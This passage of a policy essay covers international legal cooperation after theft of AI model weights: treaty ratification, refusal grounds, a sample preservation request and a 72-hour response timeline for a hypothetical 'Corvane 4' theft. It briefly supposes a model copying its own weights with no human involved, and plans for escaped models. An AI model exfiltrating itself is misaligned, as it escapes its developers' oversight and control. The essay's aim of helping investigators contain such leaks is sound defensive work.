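The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, but countries cannot yet use it to seek help with a stolen model. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam.

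The treaty's main attraction is its reach. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows India joining them in September 2026. The United States has not signed. Russia was due to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026).

The text largely copies the Budapest Convention's system of round-the-clock contacts and 60-day preservation. It adds some useful details, according to the version published by the Council of the European Union. The requesting country can say that the customer must not find out, and can later ask for more time. In a formal request, it can suggest a deadline and give reasons. The country that receives the formal request must take this into account as far as possible, and pays the ordinary costs.

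Reservations and declarations could weaken the convention even after it takes effect. Viet Nam, for example, says it will implement the convention on the basis of reciprocity and cooperation agreements with other states. A victim state without such an agreement might get little from Viet Nam's membership.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal that covers intellectual property offences and false information spread with AI, and a broader Russian one that includes the criminal use of AI. They argue that states should first show what existing law fails to cover. Existing law already treats hacking into a developer to copy its weights as unauthorised access to a computer, so a new AI offence would add little, and faster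 cooperation between states would help more.

### When there may be no crime

The two cybercrime treaties help with criminal investigations, but the country asked for help may deny that there was a crime. Under both treaties, a country generally can't refuse to preserve data just because the act is legal there, though there is a limited exception for offences the treaty doesn't list. It may still be able to refuse a later request to hand the data over.

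Someone who breaks into a developer's network has committed a crime in most countries. But a researcher who has permission to hold a model and posts it online, as apparently happened with LLaMA, may only have breached a contract. A country asked for help could also accept that copying weights is illegal but claim that the holder had permission. A dated fingerprint of the model and a list of authorised holders, both deposited before the theft, would make that claim easier to check.

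The Budapest Convention's offences require intent, and a model that copies its own weights may have no human accomplice. Police can open an investigation before they know who was responsible, but once they conclude that no person was, the other country may have no offence to help investigate, even if the copy is still running on servers there.

A new agreement on stolen weights should let countries request help in an emergency, as the Assistance Convention does. The victim's government would have to show that a dangerous model had probably escaped, but not who was to blame, so the agreement would also cover accidental leaks. To prevent abuse, the agreement could limit these requests to preserving evidence and temporarily disconnecting machines, and require the usual court orders for anything more.

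### When the government is the suspect

Both cybercrime treaties let a country refuse to help if it believes that doing so would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The Budapest Convention also allows refusal for political offences, but the physical protection treaty doesn't let members refuse legal help over nuclear theft on that ground alone. An agreement on model weights should copy the nuclear rule, because a host government could describe hacking for the state as political. The rule wouldn't help much if that government ordered the theft, since it could still easily claim that helping would harm its security.

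Asking a suspect government for help can also do harm, because a request to preserve evidence reveals which machine investigators have found. A guilty government could then delete the evidence and still promise to cooperate.

If a state is suspected of the theft, investigators should usually seek help from the other countries the file may have passed through, rather than from the suspect country. State hackers often hide their location by renting machines abroad. If a country hosting one of those machines cooperates, its records may show where the file went next, and payment records may link the machine to other attacks. If the trail leads directly to a government data centre in the suspect country, requesting legal assistance is probably useless, and the remaining options are diplomacy, sanctions and fixing the vulnerabilities the model could be used to attack.

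The United States and China would not both belong to either cybercrime treaty even if the UN convention were in force now. They do have a general agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases, signed in 2000, and both belong to INTERPOL, which has its own round-the-clock network for computer crime. These could help when a criminal in one country steals from a company in the other, but they would be much less useful if one government suspected the other of the theft.

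### A request for the Corvane theft

Suppose the rented machine that received Corvane 4 is in a friendly country that belongs to the Budapest Convention. The national agency gets Corvane's first notice at 9:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027. The agency's request could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| From | The national agency, for the prosecutor investigating the case |
| To | The host country's round-the-clock contact |
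| Suspected offence | Unauthorised access to a computer and copying of confidential data |
| Facts | A company's server sent 1.1 terabytes to the machine between 21:00 and midnight on 27 February. Nobody at the company recognises the destination |
| Certainty | 60% that a usable copy got out. An innocent explanation is still possible |
| Location | The machine's network address and the name of the rental company |
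| Preserve now | The disk and working memory, the customer and payment records, and all traffic logs since 27 February |
| Also requested | The next provider, if the file moved on. Disconnection of the machine after someone has copied its disk and memory, if national law allows |
| Reason for urgency | The customer could wipe the machine, and the rental company may delete its logs |
| Secrecy | Don't tell the customer. Use this information only for this case, and don't pass it to another country without consent |
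| Direction and costs | The host country directs the work and pays ordinary costs. The two sides agree on anything larger |
| Still to come | A formal request to search the machine and disclose the data, by 2 May |

The request leaves out Corvane's name and what its model can do. The host country doesn't need these details to find the machine, and more people would learn of the theft if the request included them. Without them, an official might treat the request as an ordinary hacking case, so the agency's duty officer should also telephone one cleared official in the host country and explain why it matters.

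The agency's deadline is 2 May, 60 days after the request. If the agency misses it, the host country no longer has to keep the data unless it has agreed to an extension.

### The first 72 hours

Neither cybercrime treaty sets a deadline in hours for the contacts to act. The times below are targets that a new agreement could include.

| Hours after the notice | Step | What it can still achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
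| 0–1 | The agency calls Corvane, finds out where the machine is and decides whether that government is safe to ask | Avoids warning the thief |
| 1–2 | Corvane asks the rental company to copy the disk and memory, then disconnect the machine under its own terms | Stops further copying from that machine |
| 2–3 | The agency sends the preservation request and telephones the host country's contact | Gives the rental company a legal duty to follow |
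| 3–12 | The host country orders the company to keep the data | Saves the evidence |
| 12–24 | The host country identifies the next provider, if there is one | Shows where to ask next |
| 24–36 | The agency sends a request to the next country | Follows the file one step further |
| 36–60 | Prosecutors send the formal request | Allows the agency to see the data, perhaps months later |
| 60–72 | The agency and Corvane review the evidence | Ends a false alarm or widens the search |

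Even if everyone met these targets, they would probably act too late to confine the file to one machine. The transfer ended at 23:40 on Saturday, about 81 hours before the agency received the notice. At 1 gigabit per second, the compressed file takes 2.4 hours to send, so the thief could have sent it on 33 times by then.

A slower connection would leave more time. At 10 megabits per second, one onward transfer takes about 10.2 days. If the thief started it as soon as the file arrived, it would be 34% complete when the rental company disconnected the machine two hours after the notice. The speed below which disconnection would interrupt the first onward transfer is the file's size divided by the time since the theft:

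8.8 trillion bits ÷ 299,000 seconds ≈ 29 megabits per second

Rented servers usually have much faster connections. Disconnecting the machine would still stop the thief from using it to supply more people, but Corvane should assume that at least one other copy exists.

Earlier detection would have helped far more than faster diplomacy. An automatic alarm that blocked the original transfer after 30 minutes would have left the thief with about a fifth of the file.

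Preserving the logs can still matter, however fast the thief's connection was. Suppose the rental company deletes traffic logs after seven days. Saturday night's records would disappear the following Saturday, 6 March, just as the 72 hours run out. A request on Wednesday would save them, but a formal request a week later would come too late.

The thief can move the file faster than governments can follow it, so the agency should send requests to every known destination at once. It should give priority to records that could identify the thief, such as payments and logins, because identifying the thief can lead investigators to copies that never appeared in the traffic logs.
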